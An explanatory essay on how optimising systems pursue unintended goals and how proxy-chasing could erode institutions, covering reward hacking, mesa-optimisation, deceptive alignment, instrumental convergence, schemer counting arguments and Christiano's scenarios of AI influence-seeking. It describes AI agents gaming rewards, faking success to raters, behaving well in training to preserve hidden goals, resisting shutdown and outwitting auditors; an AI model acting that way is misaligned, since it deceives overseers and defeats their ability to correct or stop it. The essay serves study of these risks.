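# Unintended goals in optimising systems, and how continued optimisation might erode institutions

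## Optimisation, proxies and unintended goals

Optimisation is a repeated search that keeps the options scoring best on some measure, called the objective, and drops the rest. Engineers optimise when they train an AI system, as do breeders selecting cattle, firms competing for customers and officials planning towards a target. The objective seldom covers everything people care about, and for some ninety years sociologists, economists and engineers have written about what happens to the things it leaves out. Some writers now argue that a strongly optimised system can come to behave as if it had aims nobody gave it. They say that such effects, repeated across AI systems, companies and public bodies, could gradually weaken courts, markets, science, the press and government.

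The boat-racing video game CoastRunners provides a small example of an optimising system pursuing an unintended goal. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), from the AI company OpenAI, describes a software agent trained on the game by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that bring a numerical reward. Human players take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. The developers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Their agent instead circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, timing its turns to hit each one as it came back. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, without ever finishing the course.

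The objective was the score, which the developers used as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for good racing. The fires and collisions were side effects, which are changes that optimisation causes in things the objective does not measure. The behaviour was an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not want.

Many researchers call the same thing specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gathered about sixty examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. They argue that the fault in such cases lies in the specification, not the learning algorithm. They also point out that a surprising solution can be welcome, as when the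 Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that astonished experts and proved pivotal. Judging whether a behaviour is unintended therefore requires knowing what people wanted from the system as well as what it did.

Better proxies help up to a point. OpenAI suggested letting agents learn from human demonstrations or ratings, since almost anyone watching the boat would have given it a low rating. But a rating is also a proxy. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a worse one would miss. Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches, for instance how many options it compares or how long it trains.

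### When a system has a goal

It is natural to say that the boat "wanted" points. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to tell when such talk is more than a figure of speech. He described three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can use its physics. One can use its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. Or one can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett held that if this third strategy reliably predicts a large amount of a thing's behaviour, then the thing has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

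The obvious worry about this test is that everything passes it, since even a lectern behaves exactly as though it wished to stay where it is. Dennett replied that crediting the lectern with this wish doesn't improve anyone's predictions, because anyone could already predict that it would do nothing. Robert Nozick objected that Martians who could predict a stockbroker particle by particle would have no use for the broker's aims, so the aims might exist only from the viewpoint of a limited observer. Dennett answered that these Martians would miss something real, namely that the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to try predicting behaviour from aims, but whether the strategy works is a matter of fact.

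An older and stricter test, from the psychologist William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), is whether something finds another way to the same end when its path is blocked. James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. Both move straight ahead while the way is clear. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it for ever, but Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog swims back down and around the rim.

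James took the ability to find another route to the same end to be the mark of a mind, but an example in his own chapter gives a reason to conclude less. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use its left. Some physiologists of the time inferred that the spinal cord was intelligent. One can as easily infer that finding another route requires no mind, and that James's test identifies goal-directed behaviour, which is behaviour best predicted by assuming an aim, because it reaches the same end by new routes when something blocks the old ones.

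Biologists have since tried to measure goal-directedness. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) measured two properties, persistence and plasticity, in bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and in a person following a heat gradient. Persistence is how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards its goal after a disturbance. Plasticity concerns where the thing starts. They measured it by comparing how much the path lengthened as the starting distance increased with how much it would lengthen for something that heads straight for the goal. The two properties were partly independent, and both came in degrees. Lee and McShea set no threshold above which a system counts as having a goal, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Hardly anyone would say that a ball in a bowl has a goal, even though it rolls back to the bottom after every push.

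A thermostat barely passes Dennett's test. If you assume that it "wants" the room at twenty degrees, you can predict when the boiler will come on. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer, so the system also shows some persistence. But if someone cuts the wire to the boiler, the thermostat has no other way to heat the room. Dennett noted that the same device could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagined adding an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives the device more ways to keep the room warm and makes it harder to use for anything else, which strengthens the claim that it has an aim concerning this room.

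The boat agent does better on prediction. Anyone who had assumed that it was trying to score points, and had studied the lagoon, could have foreseen what the developers did not. It is less clear how the agent would do on James's test. If OpenAI had walled off the lagoon and continued training, the training would very probably have found the next highest-scoring circuit, but that would show persistence in the search. Without further training, the finished agent might have kept ramming the wall, like the filings. OpenAI reported no such trial. Whether the persistence lies in the search or in the agent matters for any claim about what is inside a trained system.

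Bureaucracies can pass both tests. In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell described how staff in employment offices responded when managers began to rate them. Where managers counted cases handled, staff held quick, useless interviews. Where managers counted people placed in work, staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Staff changed their conduct to suit the measure, but they pursued the same end, a good rating. The flexibility comes from the clerks, who want to keep their jobs. The prediction still holds for the office as a whole, though, and legislatures did not set up employment offices to produce good ratings.

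An unintended goal is an aim that predicts a system's behaviour but that no designer or user gave it. By that definition the boat is a doubtful example, because its developers chose to reward the score and only failed to foresee how the boat would earn it. Reward hacking and unintended goals only partly overlap, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

Both tests also share the weakness that any record of past behaviour fits several aims. A system trying to finish the race and one trying to collect points would behave much the same on a course where the points lie along the way to the finish, and would differ only at the lagoon. People who worry about unintended goals worry mostly about situations that have not yet arisen. To predict which aim a system will pursue in those situations, one also needs to know how it was built, how it works internally, or how it behaves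 in trials designed to distinguish between the possible aims.

### Institutions and their erosion

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and norms that organises cooperation, such as a court system, a market or peer review in science. An organisation is a particular body with members and a budget. The journal *Science* is an organisation, and peer review is an institution that *Science* and thousands of other journals take part in. A journal can go bankrupt without harming peer review. Peer review can also fail while every journal stays open, if referees stop reading the papers.

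That second situation is institutional erosion, the loss of an institution's ability to do its work even if its formal structure remains. It differs from change, since a court that moves its hearings online may settle disputes as well as before. It also differs from closure because it has no definite date. When a parliament abolishes a tribunal, there is a date and a vote, and people can object. In an eroding court system, judges might sit and issue judgments as before, but the outcomes would depend less and less on the evidence. In an eroding market, prices would keep moving, but buyers and sellers would learn less from them about what is scarce.

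An institution's own statistics may even improve as it erodes. In the 1960s some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they had solved. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many of these confessions were false. The confessions raised the clearance rate, but they also made the sentence depend less on what the burglar had done. When a confession was false, whoever had really committed the burglary was no longer a suspect. To detect this kind of erosion, an observer needs some standard other than the number the institution is trying to raise.

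### From Merton to Christiano

The sociologist Robert Merton described the general problem in a 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action. He argued that people fail to foresee the results of their actions because of ignorance and error, but also because they want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider the others.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, brought machines into the discussion. Checkers programs of his day could learn to beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) took this as proof that a machine can escape its maker's effective control without being cleverer than its maker in general. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles, and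 a military machine trained on war games, which wins on points but sacrifices national survival. The harm in these stories requires both that the purpose given to the machine is, in his words, "merely a colorful imitation" of the real one, and that the machine works too fast for anyone to step in, so human criticism may come too late to make a difference.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

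The next year, Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. This goes further than Goodhart's law, which concerns a measure becoming unreliable. Campbell's law bears directly on institutions because it also concerns damage to the process being measured. One of his examples was Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He explained that jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. His evidence was, as he acknowledged, mostly anecdotal, but he found similar patterns in settings as different as Texas classrooms, where contractors paid by test scores taught pupils the answers,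 and Soviet factories, where a target set by weight led to production of the largest nails.

In a 2019 essay on how AI might go wrong, the AI researcher Paul Christiano combined these ideas. He argued that powerful systems could steer society by whatever is easy to measure, and that training could produce systems that seek influence.

### Where an unintended aim could sit

An unintended goal may sit inside a trained system, because training selects for behaviour and more than one inner goal can produce the same behaviour. Those who hold this view worry most about instrumental goals, such as gaining access, resources or influence, which a system pursues because they help with many other goals. An AI system with such goals might turn to influence-seeking, which is behaviour that preserves or expands its power to affect outcomes.

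Other writers trace the unintended goal to the measure being optimised. They argue that programs and officials can together cause the harm by faithfully pursuing the same bad target, even if no program has a hidden purpose. A third group points to competition, in which firms and governments that keep people in charge may lose ground to rivals that do not. One version of this view is the gradual disempowerment thesis, that people could lose influence over society step by step as institutions stop needing them. A fourth group explains the harm without unintended goals, attributing it to poor design, software faults and bad management, which engineers and regulators already know something about.

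All four could explain the same broken institution, but each would call for a different repair. Choosing between them depends partly on evidence about whether trained systems pursue goals that nobody assigned and persist when something blocks them, and whether harder optimisation worsens side effects or sometimes removes them. It also depends on what recommendation feeds, pricing software and performance targets have already done to institutions, and on Wiener's question of whether people can notice and repair the damage before it is too late.

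## The view that training can produce influence-seeking systems

Paul Christiano gave the best-known version of this view in the second half of *What failure looks like* (2019). In his account, ordinary training produces many systems that do useful work and also tend to extend their own influence. Companies and governments come to depend on these systems, and some shock then sets off a breakdown from which people cannot recover. Christiano was arguing against the stock picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one malicious machine takes its makers by surprise. He put these systems in the same class as corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies. In his view, patterns that expand their own influence tend to spread through a large system unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back.

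Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their rules of behaviour by hand. Training tries out an enormous number of policies (rules that determine what the system does in each situation) and keeps refining the ones that score well. Christiano supposed that this search would eventually reach policies with a detailed understanding of the world, and that some of these might aim at influence. Such a policy would also score well in training, because developers discard or alter systems that score badly and give more responsibility to those that score well. Developers therefore cannot use the score to distinguish a policy that aims to do the job from one that does the job to gain influence.

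### A trained model with an objective of its own

A system that does good work as a means to something else must have some objective of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described how training might produce one. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. This test is stricter than Dennett's or James's, which depend only on behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues thought that many networks of the time were like the cap, tuned by a search but doing no searching themselves.

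Training could also produce a network that plans. The network would then be a second optimiser, alongside the training process, and Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser. Programmers choose the objective that training uses, but not the network's inner objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, though they warn that the analogy is meant to be evocative and would not survive close scrutiny. Evolution selected human beings for passing on their genes, but the brains it produced pursue food, company and comfort, and some people decide to have no children.

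Why would training favour a network that does its own searching? Hubinger and colleagues give a small model. Suppose that a task contains N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different response, and that training has a budget P of search to spend. Training can spend the budget on preparing responses in advance, in which case each kind of situation gets only a share. Or it can spend an amount f(x) on building a network that does an amount x of searching whenever it meets a new situation. The total search that benefits each situation is then

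(P − f(x))/N + x.

The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second does not. If, for illustration, f(x) is x² and the budget is large enough, the best x is N/2. A network facing twenty kinds of situation would then do ten times as much searching of its own as a network facing two. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. If it is roughly right, inner search is most useful in varied work, and they suggest that developers could make it less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general one.

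The inner objective could differ from the one used in training because pursuing any of several objectives would often earn good scores, as with the boat's two possible aims. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door was red. The agent might learn to seek red things instead of doors.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues later produced a real example in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still cleared the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

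CoinRun is a clearer case of an unintended goal than the boat race, whose developers had rewarded what the boat pursued. The CoinRun agent earned its reward by collecting the coin, but its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it aims for the end of the level, a target nobody chose. The case gives less support to the rest of Christiano's argument. A network with a fixed habit of moving right and jumping over things would behave the same way without any inner search, and reaching the end of a level brings no influence. Once the researchers knew about the fault, they could also easily make it much rarer by moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels.

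An agent that runs past coins fails visibly, but Christiano's argument depends on a system that behaves well in training because of what it can gain later. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. They illustrate it with an agent that plays five rounds on a small grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Training can change the agent after each of the first two rounds, but not later. If the agent goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective to A, and it will have reached B only once. An agent that knew all this would go to A in the first two rounds, which would preserve its objective, and then go to B in the remaining three.

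The example requires the agent to have an objective that extends beyond the next adjustment, to know what training rewards, and to expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished between showing that these conditions could hold and showing that they were likely to. They wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous inner optimisers. Laboratories have since tested for such behaviour directly.

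*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a peer-reviewed paper, denies that a rational agent would tend to protect its objective. It argues that an agent makes no mistake by letting its objective change, because after the change it is not neglecting the means to any objective it has. That may be right about what rationality requires over time, but it does less to remove the worry about the grid. When the agent chooses its first move, its objective is still B, and three visits to B are better than one. A network that ranks plans by how often they lead to B would go to A first, whether or not rationality required it to.

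### Why many aims might favour influence

Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. He feared it might do so often, because a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrower target. His argument combines the claim that most goals make influence useful with the claim that training is likely to produce one of those goals instead of the intended one.

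The claim about goals is called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. He predicted that without special precautions the robot "will resist being turned off" (quoted in Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026). He also expected it to break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have programmed it to do these things, but it can't win games while it is turned off, and more computing power helps it win more of them. Omohundro described such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

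In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem. As a simple example, suppose an agent must end up in one of four states and stay there. It can go directly to state A, or to a junction where it chooses between B, C and D. If each state is equally likely to be the best by the agent's objective, then going to the junction is best in three cases out of four. The junction has no value in itself under any of these objectives and is useful only because it leads to more states.

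Of the 24 ways to rank the four states from best to worst, six put A first and the other 18 favour the junction. Turner and colleagues' proof relies on similar rearrangements. If the options beyond one action include a copy of the options beyond another, swapping the rewards between states turns objectives that favour the smaller set into objectives that favour the larger.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent starting there can do on average across many objectives. Suppose the value of each end state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in state A can expect 1/2, while an agent at a junction leading to B, C and D can take the best of three such numbers, which averages 3/4. If A is shutdown, and B, C and D are things the agent could do if it kept running, most objectives favour avoiding shutdown.

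The theorem concerns optimal policies, meaning the best possible ones for each objective, under an assumed spread of objectives. It does not describe the policies that training finds, and Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work. The result also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. Reaching B, C or D takes an extra step, so an agent that cares mostly about the next moment might prefer A. Engineers also do not choose objectives at random, and they can try to train a machine to stop on command.

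Victoria Krakovna, one of the collectors of the specification-gaming examples, and Janos Kramar tried to take that step in a 2023 argument that Clark describes. They reasoned that an agent which learns a goal compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This brings the mathematics closer to trained systems, but Clark points out that the result is analytic and assumes the agent acquires such a goal. Turner came to reject treating a reward function as a system's goal. He argued that rewards shape a network's behaviour piece by piece during training and need not become something the network pursues.

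Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* also challenges the claim about goals, using decision theory to examine what an agent would choose if its basic desires were random. According to Clark's account of the published version, Gallow found that such an agent would be biased towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later, but not towards survival. He concluded that we should not consider the agent more likely than not to promote its own survival.

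In the four-state example, most objectives might no longer favour survival if shutdown, A, counted as more than one end state. The world carries on after an agent stops, and the agent's desires may concern what happens then. If A is split into three different futures, there are three end states on each side, and an even spread of objectives favours neither survival nor shutdown.

Clark replies that the argument for agents seeking survival does not depend on their goals being drawn at random. Stopping early makes an agent less likely to achieve any goal that requires it to keep operating for some time. A chess robot has this kind of goal, as does any system with a long task to finish. However, Clark accepts that this argument establishes only the direction of the incentive, not its size. Resisting shutdown also has disadvantages and may fail, so nobody can predict that a system will act on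 the incentive without knowing how strong it is.

Arepo (2026) goes further in the October essay *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that people have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction about the world. Arepo, who disclaims expertise in the field, considers the concept a poor model of how AI systems behave, even on what Arepo takes to be its best interpretation. The essay also criticises its use in discussing the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which involved OpenAI's agents, and calls for a framework with more empirical grounding.

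The charge of vagueness fits much informal writing, but not the work of Turner and colleagues, who define power exactly and state their assumptions. That precision also makes their theorem narrow, and citing it as a forecast about a commercial AI system means dropping most of those assumptions. Arepo is right to ask for evidence from the systems themselves. But an idea too weak to support a forecast can still help people decide what to test, such as whether a system resists shutdown.

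### The dispute over counting goals

Training need not pick a goal at random, even if most possible goals make influence useful. The counting argument holds that training will probably pick a bad goal because there are more bad goals than good ones. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith gave a version of it for "schemers", models that behave well in training to gain power later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, whereas a model that is not scheming needs a fairly specific one. If this argument is right, then other things being equal, training is likely to produce a schemer.

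Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody of the counting argument. They used an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 worked examples to add two numbers of up to four digits. Such networks learn to solve new problems, but by the logic of counting, this one should have memorised the examples and failed at everything else. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and almost every function that gets the 992 examples right gives nonsense for the other problems. Larger networks can represent an even greater number of useless functions, yet they usually generalise better.

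The useless networks are not hard to reach, either. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. Many of them lay close to the networks that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training somehow does not produce them. The number of possible bad outcomes is therefore a poor guide to how often they occur.

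Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes are equally probable when nothing favours any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides the outcomes. If one divides them only into an event happening or not happening, any event has a probability of one half. This is also why splitting shutdown into three futures changed the answer in the four-state example.

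Carlsmith put more trust in a looser version of the argument, which holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. Belrose and Pope responded that people could once have said the same about networks memorising their training examples. Critics objected that engineers had worked for years on methods that generalise, and that nobody has yet done the equivalent for scheming. The comparison is also weak because engineers can detect memorisation by trying a network on new examples, whereas tests would not expose a scheming model that behaves well whenever it recognises one. The parody defeats the inference from "more schemers are possible" to "training will probably produce one", but it does not establish how often training will do so.

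Belrose and Pope also doubt that inner objectives matter much. Like Dennett, they treat talk of goals as a way of describing patterns in behaviour. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many operating plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. This planner searches and has an inner objective. They argue that with more search it would find plans that fool the rating program, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's administrator.

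That is a good reason not to assume that inner search leads to coherent scheming, but it depends on the rating program having learned only the surface features of past plans. It would not apply to a planner that could accurately predict the consequences of its actions. And even if a hospital's software does not seek power, a hospital that never operates has still stopped doing its work.

Christiano's own reassurance also concerns how training works. Because training modifies successful policies gradually, a policy might be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this could help, because a search that proceeds by small improvements will find a complicated inner planner only if nearly every step towards it raises the score, and a partial planner may not raise it at all. But they also argue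 that pursuing a proxy takes less machinery than pursuing the intended objective and working out how the proxy serves it, so a model may become good at pursuing proxies first.

Christiano did not expect the reassurance to last, because once a model was sophisticated enough, making it slightly more influence-seeking could improve its score as much as giving it a slightly better grasp of the intended goal. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to avoid it. He offered no experiment or calculation to support these judgements. The counting dispute weakens his main reason for expecting influence-seeking to be common, but it does not affect his argument that an influence-seeking policy would score well if training found one, or his account of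 what would happen next.

### From "immune systems" to breakdown

Some influence-seeking systems might come through training. Christiano argues that if people then test systems and give responsibility only to those that seem harmless and straightforward, seeming harmless becomes the best way to gain influence. A careless test could make the problem worse, because influence-seeking systems would game whatever standard the testers applied. The clerks in Campbell's employment offices gamed their ratings in much the same way, but a manager could at least sit in on an interview and see that it was useless.

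Christiano called attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". They depend on the suppressor knowing or understanding something that the influence-seeker does not. For example, an auditor can catch a corrupt official because the auditor can follow the accounts. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people will need other AI systems to audit them. Training could make those systems influence-seeking too. An influence-seeker that could outthink its auditors might also escape detection or use them for its own purposes.

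This argument understates some advantages of overseeing software rather than people. Developers can run the same model thousands of times in staged situations, examine its internal workings and erase its memory between trials, which no auditor can do to an official. An automated inspector with a narrow task, such as spotting forged records, might also have nothing to gain by letting forgeries through. But these advantages shrink if the model can recognise a staged situation, or if the inspector is itself a general system with wide responsibilities. Christiano thought it might help to avoid training a whole system end to end on a single objective, because people would then understand its reasoning better. He added that once influence-seeking patterns existed, they would have more opportunities to spread in a messy world of many interacting systems.

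In his account, influence-seeking systems at first gain influence by being useful. They make money for their owners and give policy advice that seems reasonable. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money, or an automated law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists officials' attempts to shut it down. People understand the danger in general but cannot tell how large it is, and precautions are expensive. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more.

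While society can still recover from many automated systems failing together, a system that seeks influence does best by behaving well, because people can replace it. Once society can no longer recover, the system may have more to gain from its position after a collapse than from continued cooperation. Christiano expected this point to come first during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse. Other systems would then face conditions unlike those of their training, and frightened people would make mistakes of their own. At the time this might look like any other breakdown of a complicated system, but afterwards people would be left with a number of powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of.

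He also described a version with no visible catastrophe. As police forces, government offices and armies automate, their leaders come to rely on machinery too complex for anyone to follow. One day a military commander gives an order and nothing happens, and any attempt to respond has to pass through the same machinery. The army would still have its ranks, budget and chain of command on paper, which makes this an extreme case of institutional erosion.

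Both versions assume systems that can judge when to cooperate and when to stop. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training could instead produce a tendency to seek power that serves no further goal. A model might pick this up from the characters it learns to imitate, or from reinforcement learning. The same model could be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether a larger plan could work, so it might successfully carry out dangerous steps in a hopeless bid for power. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before that of well-judged power-seeking. Such attempts could do serious harm, but they would also be hard to miss and might give people the warning that Christiano feared would never come.

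## The view that pursuing a measurable target is enough to do the damage

In the first half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that companies, police forces and legislatures could stop serving people simply because everyone involved, human or machine, gets better at hitting targets that are easy to measure. His argument does not require any system to seek power.

Christiano's first example is a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and use more of the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice can't work this way, because no early result shows whether the help was any good. The helper has to understand why a piece of advice would lead to a better decision. Trial and error is therefore better at persuading people than at informing them, better at reducing reported crime than at preventing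 crime, and better at raising people's reported satisfaction than at helping them live well. He thought that institutions already favoured aims that were easy to measure, and that machine learning would strengthen this bias because it can try a huge number of strategies.

Part of the trouble is that some information arrives too late to be included in the measure. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of scientific journals, whose editors would ideally know before accepting a study whether other researchers could replicate it. They cannot find out in time, so a university that appoints people by their publication records is using a measure that leaves out whether their studies replicate, which the university cares about.

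Christiano expected proxies that work tolerably today to stop tracking what they are meant to measure. Profit would at first reflect value to customers, but companies searching ever harder for profit would eventually get most of it by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Police forces would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, but would end up doing so by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complained. Legislators would pass laws that seemed to address real problems, but eventually the laws would seem to work mainly because they made the problems harder to see. Investors would surround themselves with advisers who wrongly persuaded them that their money was changing the world.

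For a while people would notice the abuses, improve the proxies and ban particular tricks. The argument's most important claim is that these repairs would stop working. As society became more complicated, people would no longer be able to work out by reasoning which repairs would help. They would have to find them by trial and error too, judging the results by something easy to measure. A government might, for example, replace its crime figures with a survey of how safe people feel, and then keep whichever police reforms raised the survey results. Eventually, Christiano wrote, millions of optimisers pursuing simple goals would also be working against any large repair.

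He called this "going out with a whimper". People would get richer for a time, and well-informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. He conceded that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying. He offered no data for this scenario, but other researchers have examined how proxies fail and when the failure is harmful.

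### Four ways a proxy fails

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that relying on a measure can break its connection with the goal.

Regressional failure comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a university admits applicants by exam score, which reflects both ability and luck on the day. The highest scorers will tend to be both able and lucky. If luck varies as much as ability does, and both follow a bell curve, applicants who score 30 points above average will on average be only 15 points above average in ability. This happens with any inexact measure, but the damage is mild because high scorers are still more able on average than low scorers, and admissions staff can allow for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest of the four failures to overcome.

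Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. A supervisor who treats a bank's profits as a sign of good management may be roughly right about most banks, but the most profitable bank may be the one taking the largest hidden risks. The more strongly the supervisor favours profitable banks, the less the favoured banks resemble the ones that made profit look like a good guide. Such failures are harder to anticipate than those caused by noise, because the relationship can change sharply.

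In causal failure, someone acts on the measure without affecting whatever linked it to the goal. For example, a university may notice that students who attend lectures learn more, and make attendance compulsory. If interest in the subject was causing both the attendance and the learning, the rule will raise attendance without teaching anyone much. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) suggests that students who attend only because of the rule may sleep through the lectures.

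Adversarial failure involves other people with their own aims. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, describe a case from Hanoi in 1902, when French colonial officials who feared plague paid for dead rats. The corpses piled up and became a nuisance, so the officials offered a cent for each tail instead. Residents delivered thousands. Soon live rats without tails were running about the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the reward. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

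These failures need different fixes. A longer exam would reduce the role of luck, but a more accurate count of rat tails would not have stopped anyone from farming rats. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the failures often occur together. Christiano's police force would show at least two of them, since a very low number of complaints can mean something different from a fairly low one, and officers have their own reasons to keep the number down.

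### When neglect becomes costly

A proxy can leave things out without doing much harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when the harm is large. In its model, people value several features of the world and always prefer more of each, but the designers of a machine give it an objective that counts only some of them. All the features draw on the same limited resources. The machine continues until its objective is as high as possible, and nobody changes the objective along the way.

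If the process settles down under these assumptions, every feature that the objective omits ends at its lowest possible level. As long as any of an omitted feature remains, the machine can reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the objective includes. This happens even if the objective gives no reward for reducing the omitted feature itself.

That might still be tolerable, depending on how low the lowest level is. The main theorem adds two conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes value to people below any given level. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which holds if, roughly speaking, each feature matters less and less as there is more of it. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The result holds whichever features the designers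 count, provided they leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommendation system that counts advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not content diversity or community well-being. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly.

To get a sense of the size of the effect, imagine a food-safety agency with 100 units of staff effort to divide between inspecting restaurants and advising them. Each extra unit of effort on a task achieves less than the one before, so suppose that the true value of the agency's work is √(effort on inspection) + √(effort on advice), and that its ministry sees only the first term, the value of inspection.

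| Effort on inspection | Effort on advice | Score the ministry sees | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

Moving the first ten units away from advice reduces true value by less than 0.1, and moving the last ten reduces it by 2.6. An agency that starts to pursue its score will therefore see almost no harm at first. The ministry will see the score rise by two fifths, from 7.1 to 10, while the value of the work falls by nearly a third.

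If the ministry doubles the budget and the agency keeps ignoring advice, true value returns to 14.1. Anyone comparing this with the agency's original result would conclude that nothing had gone wrong, although the same money divided evenly would have produced 20. Growth can hide the loss, which is one reason Christiano's picture of a society getting richer while losing its way is not a contradiction.

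The agency's loss is also limited, because its staff cannot put less than no effort into advice, whereas the theorem's unlimited losses require a neglected feature that can keep getting worse. But the agency could still lose all its value if the two tasks were useless without each other. If true value is √(effort on inspection × effort on advice), an even split now gives 50, and putting all the effort into inspection gives zero, however large the budget. Courts may be more like this, since hearing more cases is of little use if the judges take bribes. Chasing a measure may waste only some of an institution's potential or destroy its function, depending on whether the institution can work without the things it neglects, and this will differ from one institution to another.

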